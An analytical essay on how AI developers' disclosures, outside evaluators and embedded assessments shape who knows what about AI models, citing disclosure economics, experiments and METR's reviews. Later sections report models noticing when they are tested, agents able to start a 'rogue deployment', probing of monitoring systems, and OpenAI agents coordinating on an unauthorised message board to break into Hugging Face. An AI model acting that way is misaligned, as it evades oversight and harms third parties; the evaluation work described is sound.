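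METR later saw the data and, the Indian Express reports, estimated that the AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

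According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given the lower figure of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models. METR can have learned very little from that figure, since it had the missing scores. For a general reader, the figure was a fairly good approximation of what METR knew. So the headline rate was mostly a substitute for inside knowledge, while the chart was more useful to people with prior knowledge.

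### How outsiders' knowledge changes what developers publish

A developer that knows its readers are well informed may publish either more or less as a result. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) studies this choice for a company manager whose investors have private information, and finds that the effect depends on why managers stay silent. Better-informed investors lead to less disclosure if publishing is costly and everyone knows the manager has a result, but to more disclosure if the manager may have no result.

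The earlier examples of silent developers can illustrate both cases in a much simpler setting than Banerjee and colleagues use. When a developer loses 20 points by publishing, developers publish scores above 40. Suppose an evaluator discovers the scores of half the silent developers and tells customers, without revealing anything that helps rivals. A developer with a score of 60 would be left with 40 if it published, but it expects 50 if it stays silent, because the evaluator may well report its good score without the developer losing those points. The threshold for publishing therefore rises to 80.

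In the other case, one developer in five has no result, and the rest publish only if they score above 31. If an evaluator can find out that half of those hiding a result ran the test, and expose them, hiding becomes less attractive and the threshold for publishing falls to 25.

| Reason for silence | Lowest score published without the evaluator | Lowest score published with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
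| Publishing costs 20 points | 40 | 80 |
| One developer in five has no result | 31 | 25 |

When publishing is costly, customers are worse informed with the evaluator than without it. Their average remaining uncertainty rises from 53 to 213, because developers withhold more scores when there is an evaluator, and it finds only half of the scores they withhold. A real evaluator might find more, and its reports would have other uses.

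Banerjee and colleagues suggest how to tell the two cases apart. A company that blacks out part of a document evidently has the information, so Anthropic's redactions of METR's report belong in the first row. A system card that doesn't mention a test for biological risks could belong in the second. In that case, an evaluator that can find out which tests the company ran should encourage disclosure.

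Most earlier models predicted that public information from other sources would make managers disclose less, because investors who are less uncertain infer less from silence. Banerjee and colleagues find that it can make managers disclose more when investors also have private information. More public information makes investors trade less on what they know privately, so if a company stays silent, its share price reflects less of its good news. The manager then has more reason to announce the news. When disclosure is costly, this effect outweighs the first if the cost is high and investors' private information is precise.

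### Testers who rely less on their own results

Diamond argued that some people won't pay for a test once the developer has published one. Public information can also lead people who have already done their own tests to give those tests less weight. Goldstein and Yang (2019), in *Good disclosure, bad disclosure*, show that this can leave decision makers worse informed. In their model, a bank deciding whether to lend to a company learns from the company's share price, which combines the private knowledge of many traders. When the company discloses something the bank wants to know, traders rely more on the disclosure and less on their own information, so the bank learns less from the price.

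A legislator who follows what testers say about an AI model is in a similar position, though the testers give opinions rather than trade. In the baseline, many testers each run a private test with a noise variance of 25 and post their best estimate of the model's capability. The legislator learns the average of these posts, with an error variance of 4.

Without a public score, each tester weights their own test at 0.8 and what everyone expected beforehand at 0.2. The legislator can undo this weighting by dividing by 0.8, but this also magnifies the error, leaving an uncertainty of 5.9. If the developer publishes a score with a noise variance of 25, testers weight their own results at only 0.44, so undoing the weighting magnifies the error much more. The legislator's uncertainty rises to 10.1, even though they can also use the public score.

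Publication does harm here only because the legislator was getting such an accurate average of the testers' opinions. If the error variance of that average were 100 instead of 4, the public score would reduce the legislator's uncertainty from 61 to 19. Most legislators are probably closer to this second case, since they hear from a few testers rather than getting a reliable average of hundreds. Testers could also avoid the problem by posting their raw results instead of their overall opinions.

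Goldstein and Yang find that disclosing what the decision maker already knows is always helpful. For example, a hospital may know exactly how fast an AI model is but not how often it makes mistakes, while reviewers give one overall rating that reflects both. If the developer publishes accurate speeds, reviewers no longer need to rely on their own impressions of speed. Differences in their ratings then depend more on the mistakes they found, so the hospital can learn more about those mistakes from the ratings.

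## What experiments and market data show about who learns

Theories of disclosure disagree about who learns from it partly because they assume different readers. In some models, general readers understand every published result and are suspicious whenever one is withheld, while in others they understand none of the results. Experiments can show which assumption is closer to the truth, and share trading gives some idea of how much some investors know compared with others. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used simulated AI systems or no AI at all, and the trading data concern investors reading company accounts rather than people reading system cards.

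### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people choose an AI system when some of the available systems are bad. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Few had much experience of these tasks. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

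Good systems were right 90% of the time. The rest, which the researchers called lemons (American slang for bad used cars), were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers replaced all ten after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. A high-scoring lemon resembles a model that does well on a benchmark but badly in real use. A final group saw the names, the score and a rating of each system's training data, which exposed all the lemons. The researchers tested this full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons. That group had 30 people, while the other six had 50 each.

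Participants who saw scores knew how often lemons scored highly, so they could in principle work out how far to trust a high score. If L is the share of lemons, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a high-scoring system is good as

(1 − L) / (1 − L + L/3).

With six lemons, the chance that a high-scoring system isn't a lemon is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A high-scoring system is right 65% of the time, compared with 45% for one picked at random. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, so an average person should delegate if scores are available and decide alone if they aren't. With three lemons, delegating is always better, and with nine it is better only under full disclosure.

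| Lemons among the ten systems | Random system is right | High-scoring system is right | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines people who saw scores with people who saw only names, because seeing scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. Both groups used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

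Scores helped people choose better systems. People who saw scores got 1.2 more decisions right out of ten than people who didn't when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3, which could be chance. People who saw scores did barely worse with six lemons than with three.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common. They report that participants chose lemons 15 percentage points too often with six lemons and 55 points too often with nine. The researchers probably compared people's choices with the share of high-scoring lemons in the whole pool, which was three in ten. They can't have used Bayes' rule for the second figure, because three-quarters of the high-scoring systems in that market were lemons, so the excess could be at most 25 points. If they did use the whole pool, participants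 in that market chose lemons about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always picked a high score. With six lemons, comparing participants with someone who always picked a high score leaves an excess of about 2 points. People therefore seem to have followed the scores fairly well throughout, and the scores helped less in bad markets mainly because they were less informative there.

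The same numbers show how much scores could narrow the information gap between an evaluator and a user. Suppose the evaluator can recognise every lemon, and a good system counts as 1 and a lemon as 0. Without scores, the user's uncertainty about a system is L(1 − L), or 0.24 with six lemons. Applying Bayes' rule to the scores reduces this to an average of 0.13. The evaluator's uncertainty is zero with or without scores, so the gap shrinks by 44%. It would shrink by 58% with three lemons but only 17% with nine.

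This gives some support to the view that publishing results narrows the gap. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, some customers gain nothing from disclosure, but these participants, who knew little about the tasks, clearly gained from a single imperfect number. However, their conditions were unusually easy. They had passed a test of whether they understood the instructions, and each score appeared when they pointed at a system, whereas a reader of a 30,000-word system card has to search for the equivalent number.

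### When people know which system is good

With full disclosure, participants nearly always avoided the lemons when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the system they could identify as good was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 coins (almost 20%) less than if they had delegated every decision. At 30 coins per correct answer, that difference equals about five more mistakes in 30 decisions, and it implies that participants were right only about half the time when they decided for themselves.

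Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for reasons that no rating could address, but the experiment didn't test these explanations. People who received the missing information still didn't get its full benefit. A legislator who learns from a developer that a model is dangerous may likewise do nothing.

Full disclosure was still much better than scores alone. In the market with nine lemons, it raised the number of correct answers by 3 in ten, compared with 0.3 in ten for scores alone. A rule requiring developers to publish accuracy but not information about training data would have achieved almost nothing there. Erlei and colleagues nevertheless recommend simple disclosures over complete ones, partly because people with scores in the market with three lemons did as well as people with full disclosure in the market with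 nine. That comparison changes both the type of disclosure and the number of lemons. The researchers didn't test full disclosure with three lemons, where it might have done better still, since a good system was available in every market.

The experiment probably overstates how much scores help. Its lemons were right 15% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question, and few real products are that bad. If lemons had been right half the time, choosing a system with a high score would have beaten a random choice by 11 points rather than 20 in the market with six lemons, and people would have benefited from delegating even without scores.

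Skill may have mattered, since participants who rated their own understanding of AI more highly earned more, although they delegated about as often as others. They may have read the scores better or been better at spotting fake reviews. Nobody in the experiment could test a system or had tested one before, so the experiment can't show whether an outside evaluator would have learned more or less from the same label than they did.

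### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In that experiment, every system in a group came with the same kind of label, but a developer can choose to publish nothing. According to the unravelling argument, this won't work because readers will assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple two-player game. The sender knew something that the receiver didn't and decided whether to disclose it. The receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed.

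Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, and found that receivers' actions closely followed their beliefs. This means many receivers really thought the hidden information was better than it was, and weren't just careless. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld, so senders were taking advantage of receivers' trust.

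Suppose that, in the example of ten developers with scores from 1 to 10, customers can see which developers are silent but adjust their beliefs only halfway from the overall average of 5.5 to the silent developers' true average. The developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 then stay silent, and customers value their models at 3.75, when the true average is 2. The developer with a score of 4 publishes, because its score is slightly above 3.75.

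| How customers react to silence | Developers that gain from silence | Customers' estimate | True average | Customers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjust halfway | 1 to 3 | 3.75 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Ignore it | 1 to 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.1 |

The last column is an average over all ten developers, and it would be 8.25 if none of them published. Customers who are only half as sceptical as they should be learn most of what they could, and even customers who ignore silence learn half of it. But all the remaining mistakes are about the worst models, which customers overrate on average. If the scores measured safety, these would be the models that general readers most needed to know about. An evaluator who tested them would know how bad they were, so the gap in knowledge between evaluators and general readers would be widest for the models where it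 could do the most harm.

Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", so people might learn to distrust silence after seeing enough cases of what was withheld. Readers of system cards get little of this feedback. Someone who notices that a card has no test for biological risks will rarely find out later whether the developer had a bad result. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was an exception, because it let readers compare a vague public statement with a better informed party's conclusion.

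Erlei and colleagues' participants got feedback after each decision on whether the answer was right, but they still didn't learn much about how many systems were lemons. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses didn't improve significantly over the 30 decisions. A randomly chosen system was three times as likely to answer correctly in the best market as in the worst, so ten uses would normally let a perfect reasoner tell the two markets apart with odds of at least 70 to 1. Feedback may need to be more direct, such as an auditor's statement that a company ran a test and left out the result.

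### Trading around earnings announcements

A share dealer that fears its customers know more than it does can widen the spread between its buying and selling prices. It can also reduce the depth, the number of shares it will trade at those prices.

Lee, Mucklow and Ready (1993), in *Spreads, Depths, and the Impact of Earnings Information*, found that dealers on the New York Stock Exchange widened their spreads and offered to trade fewer shares at their quoted prices before earnings announcements. These changes were larger before announcements that moved the share price more, so dealers seem to have had some idea of when private information was most valuable. Spreads were also wider after announcements, but this effect disappeared quickly once the researchers allowed for heavier trading.

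Before an announcement, some traders may already know the figures, an advantage that publication removes. After it, as Kim and Verrecchia described, skilled traders may work out more from the figures than others can. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with both advantages, but suggest that the second is brief.

Other data show how hard it is to measure an information gap from prices. For the ten large companies Furfine studied, spreads tended to rise on the day of an announcement, though for most companies the rise could have been chance. IBM's spread rose by 1.4 cents from an average of 5.2 cents. But depth often rose too. Dealers in Coca-Cola shares offered to trade about 740 more shares than their usual 2,330. The wider spread suggests that dealers were more worried about private information, but the greater depth suggests the opposite, so Furfine preferred to measure how far each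 trade moved the price.

*Daily closing inside spreads and trading volumes around earnings announcements* reports the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. End-of-day spreads began to narrow 15 days before an announcement, narrowed further by the end of announcement day, and took up to 90 days to return to their earlier width. Lee and colleagues followed prices throughout the day, so they could detect brief changes that had disappeared by the close. This may explain part of the difference, but it can't easily explain two weeks of narrowing. Spreads also cover the cost of processing orders and the risk of holding shares, which both change with the amount of trading, so a narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean that investors' knowledge has become more equal.

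The effect may also depend on the kind of news. Furfine describes a 2004 study by Green, which found that trades in US government bonds carried more private information after the release of economic data. Furfine suggests that such data may give traders more to disagree about. Researchers at the time disagreed on whether public news creates private information or removes it. A long system card full of unfamiliar tests probably leaves more room for disagreement than a company's quarterly profit, so the bond market may be the better guide to what happens just after a developer publishes a system card.

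Long-run evidence is more favourable to disclosure. *Does Earnings Quality Affect Information Asymmetry?* (2007) uses trading costs to measure how unequally informed investors are across a large sample of American companies, and finds more inequality where earnings quality is poor. Earnings quality is roughly how well reported profits reflect the state of the business. The link holds both for the part of quality that comes from the nature of the business and for the part that managers control. It is strongest where investors have few other good sources of information about a company. If AI is similar, clear reporting matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

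The short-run and long-run findings are compatible because studies of announcements follow the same company over a few days, while this one compares companies with each other. Suppose a company with poor reports has a spread of 6 cents every day, and a company with good reports has a spread of 4 cents that widens to 7 cents for three days around each quarterly announcement. Over a quarter of 63 trading days, the second company's spread averages only 4.1 cents. Similarly, skilled readers could gain an advantage each time a developer publishes a system card and still have a smaller advantage overall than if the developer published nothing.

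The comparison between companies doesn't prove that better reports caused the smaller gap. A company with a simple, stable business can easily produce reliable accounts, and outsiders would find it easier to understand even without them. The finding about the part that managers control is some evidence against this explanation, but managers with nothing to hide may also choose to report more clearly.

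Spreads show that dealers fear somebody is better informed, but not who that is. Lee got closer to identifying the informed traders in *Earnings news and small traders* by working out whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. An unusually large number of seller-started trades just before bad news suggests that the news leaked. Researchers could apply this method to bitcoin trading before December 2, 2026, when the NSA warned the public about the cryptographic weaknesses. Because the price had been falling all year, a surge in seller-started trades would not prove that anyone had traded on a private briefing, but its absence would be reassuring.

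### Forecasts of AI progress

Everyone can see benchmark results for public models, but some groups made much better use of them than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

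| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
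| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were much too low, though higher than most people's. One reason Todd gives for the mistake is a misreading of published scores. Todd didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% was as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Under item response theory, the method behind Epoch's and Anthropic's capability indices, an improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% on one benchmark would similarly take it from 10% to about 18% on an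 easier one of the same kind. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. After correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

Two people can read the same number correctly and still learn different things from it. A general reader who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% will probably conclude that the model is still hopeless. Someone who knows from earlier benchmarks how scores usually grow will expect it to be much better within a year or two, even without private information about the model.

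Todd's ranking does not show that company leaders are the best readers of public results. They also use unreleased models, so they had already seen some of the progress that others were trying to predict. They have a financial reason to forecast rapid progress, whatever they privately believe, and when progress is in fact rapid, exaggeration is hard to distinguish from good judgement. If progress had stalled in 2026, the superforecasters might have come first. Most of the questions also depended on how fast AI in general would improve, so they are closer to one test of each group than to half a dozen independent tests.

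Expertise didn't reliably help either. The researchers who expected a major mathematical problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences, and they were wrong by 28 years. They answered in December 2024. Todd, who joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, had seen eight more months of results but still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. But it too underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

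The most direct way to find out whose knowledge grows is to measure what evaluators and general readers believe before and after they read the same AI disclosure, which neither Todd nor Erlei and colleagues did. Researchers could ask people to estimate a fact about a new model, such as how often it completes a day-long programming task, before and after they read its system card, then compare each group's squared errors with a result measured later. To separate the explanations that Todd's data mix together, they would need at least three groups: evaluators who had already tested the model, equally skilled evaluators who hadn't, and general readers. Comparing the two groups of evaluators would show the effect of private knowledge, and comparing the general readers with the evaluators who hadn't tested the model would show the effect of skill. Paying everyone for accuracy would remove most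 of the reason to exaggerate.

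## Whether outside evaluators can check results and inform the public

General readers can't test an AI model properly, but they can learn from an evaluator that has. Private access immediately narrows the gap between what the developer knows and what the evaluator knows. General readers benefit only if they trust the evaluator and it can check the developer's claim and freely report what it finds.

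Suppose private access cuts an evaluator's remaining uncertainty from the baseline of 20 to 5. The developer's uncertainty is 4, so its lead over the evaluator shrinks from 16 to 1. The general reader's uncertainty is still 100, so the evaluator's lead over the reader grows from 80 to 95. If the evaluator then publishes its conclusion, the reader's uncertainty could fall to 20, as with a clear published result, or only to 80 if redactions or distrust make the report less useful.

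### What an evaluator can check

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it can check | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | One model beat another by more than chance | The developer ran the test as described |
| Public model | The model gets the published score | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Deeper access to models | A model can't do something dangerous | How the company uses and supervises the model |
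| Internal documents | The company's evidence supports its public statement | The documents are complete and match what staff do |
| Staff and working systems | A safety system works as the company says | Nothing important lies outside the agreed scope |

Readers can check from published text alone whether chance could explain one model's lead over another, as it could for the Terminal-Bench scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is advice from Canada's member of an international network of government AI institutes. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better.

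An evaluator with access to the public model can repeat the test if that model is the version originally tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would identify the model without revealing how it works. A developer willing to swap models might also mislabel them, so evaluators would need a way to verify the ID.

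Deeper access matters most when evaluators test for dangerous abilities. If a public model refuses to answer a question about making a virus, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards shows which is true, and comparing the two versions shows how well the safeguards work. Information about the training data can also change what a result means. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues note that this is less impressive if the training data included many TikZ drawings of animals.

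Documents from a company let an evaluator compare its public statements with its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's February risk report. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

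A company's documents may describe how a system should work rather than how it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining them with interviews and direct tests of the company's systems. Staff may tell an evaluator about problems that nobody has written down, including some they haven't raised with management. But they may also censor themselves when an evaluator is present.

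Tests of behaviour are less informative if the model suspects that it is being tested. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned this possibility rose from 2% to over 20%. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work, and that a harmless model always passes the test. A pass lowers that estimate to 7% if a saboteur would pass 30% of the time, but only to 19% if a saboteur recognises the test and passes 95% of the time. Embedded evaluators can also examine versions of the model saved during training and records of its ordinary use, evidence that depends less on a staged test.

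### Secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, and evaluators have secrets of their own. Let P_D be the information a developer wants to keep private and R_E the information an evaluator needs from it. Define P_E and R_D the same way for the evaluator's secrets and the developer's needs. Bucknall and colleagues say that a mutual privacy problem exists if

P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

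which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

For example, an evaluator may need to know whether its test questions were in the training data. Someone has to compare the two, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the data, and if the evaluator hands over the questions, the developer could train the next model on them. Even an ordinary test can expose the questions if it runs on the developer's computers, which is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully private ones. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions.

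Embedded assessments mainly address the developer's concern about leaks, because evaluators who use company laptops on company premises are less likely to leak anything than those who log in from elsewhere. Leaks are a real risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. But embedded assessments also let the company see what evaluators do on its laptops. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

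### METR's embedded assessments

The first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's own AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, at least some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought one flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped.

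METR published some of these findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

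The next embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

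OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

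| | Four companies, February to March 2026 | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information about their use | Records of the agents, and staff | Internal tools much like those of the company's risk assessors |
| Who controlled redactions | Each company, for its own non-public information | OpenAI, for everything non-public except the scope and terms | Anthropic, within limits |
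| Did METR need approval to publish? | Not for the report, but each company could withdraw silently beforehand | Yes, for any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | No, apart from the limited redactions |

METR's terms seem to have improved by October, although Anthropic's redactions made METR's freedom to publish less useful. The OpenAI report also lost detail. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

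The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on the conclusions, but can't check them as thoroughly as OpenAI can.

The OpenAI investigation illustrates the distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). OpenAI first gave the evaluators about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could have missed agents that behaved differently. After the evaluators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, some of which they already had. The evaluators then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one, to estimate how much was still missing. Without this check, their conclusions about the agents would have been much weaker.

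Even with good records, the evaluators had too much to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

In October, METR published the results of another three-week exercise at OpenAI. Short visits like these have two weaknesses that better access won't fix. A company's internal systems change quickly, so findings go out of date. And if a company decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose times when it expects favorable findings. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence. American nuclear regulators already station at least two inspectors at each plant.

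### What evaluators publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to report an embedded assessment. In each case they assume that the developer itself sees the full findings.

| | What the public learns | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | Least, though the findings may still prompt internal improvements |
| Statement that a review occurred | Who assessed whom, when and for what purpose | Little, since the findings stay private |
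| Summary report | Main findings, access received, limitations and recommendations | Possible embarrassment or legal trouble, and some work to remove secrets |
| Detailed report | All of that, plus the methods, evidence and reasoning | More work and delay, and a greater risk of revealing weaknesses or trade secrets |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text and say whether any redactions mattered, and the developer would publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a developer remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, security-sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding about a product is usually commercially sensitive too, so someone other than the developer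 would have to decide the difficult cases.

An agreement can also include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. This may persuade more companies to take part, but it brings back selective reporting. Suppose each company's safety claim has an even chance of being true. A company doesn't know whether its claim is true when it invites an evaluator, but the evaluator always finds out. Suppose also that half of all companies take part, and that any company with a bad result uses its exit clause. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, readers' remaining uncertainty is 0.25 when nobody assesses anything.

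| Rule | Readers' remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes every result | 0.125 |
| A company can leave without anyone knowing it took part | 0.167 |
| A company can block the findings, but readers know it took part | 0.125 |

In the last row, readers learn as much as if the evaluator had published everything, because only a company with a bad result would block publication. This is another case of unravelling, and it depends on readers suspecting that an unpublished result is bad. If they instead assume that all is well because an assessment took place, their uncertainty rises to 0.375, which is worse than having no assessments. Charnock and colleagues warn about this false sense of security. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the warning is justified, because people in it were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

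METR's pilot with four companies used the rule in the middle row, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR may have had no choice, since it was asking for a kind of access that companies had rarely given. In the example, letting companies withdraw silently leaves readers better informed if it raises participation from half of all companies to more than two-thirds, but it becomes hard to justify after that.

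### What readers need to know about an evaluation

A published report can still leave readers unsure how much to trust it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record of an evaluation's context, covering who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. For each item, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

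Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered these points, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity, which covers selection and payment. All seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero on integrity. Only three reports scored higher, and all three were written by developers.

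The scores measure only what a report discloses, so an evaluator that says nobody reviewed its work, and explains why, gets full marks for review. Readers can still use that disclosure to decide how much weight to give the result. Several evaluators have since adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest.

ISED asks for much of the same information, but it also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and some other test questions so that these stay out of future training data. Evaluators can still describe how they built a secret test, and perhaps give an invented example. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

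This arrangement leaves general readers less informed than developers and outside evaluators by design, but they may not lose much. A legislator has little use for the prompt that defeated a safeguard, and would benefit more from knowing that an evaluator defeated it, how long that took, and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

### The companies' pledge and evaluators' independence

In September 2026, President Trump met the leaders of major AI companies and unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. They pledged to monitor their AI systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" help assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the steps are voluntary and that evaluators have little bargaining power with the companies.

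OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and ended up with four days. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Judging by NPR's description of the September pledge, OpenAI could allow even less time and still keep it in full.

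Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, argued that companies can almost dictate their terms to outside evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but requiring companies to hire an auditor doesn't by itself guarantee the auditor enough time.

Evaluators may also have reasons to go easy on a developer. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to sell AI tools to businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships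 with employees of AI companies.

METR has been unusually open about how its need for good relationships with the companies affects its work. In its account of the four-company pilot, it admits that this need influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions. Readers should probably take the report's criticisms seriously, since METR had reasons to leave them out, but shouldn't infer much from the absence of others.

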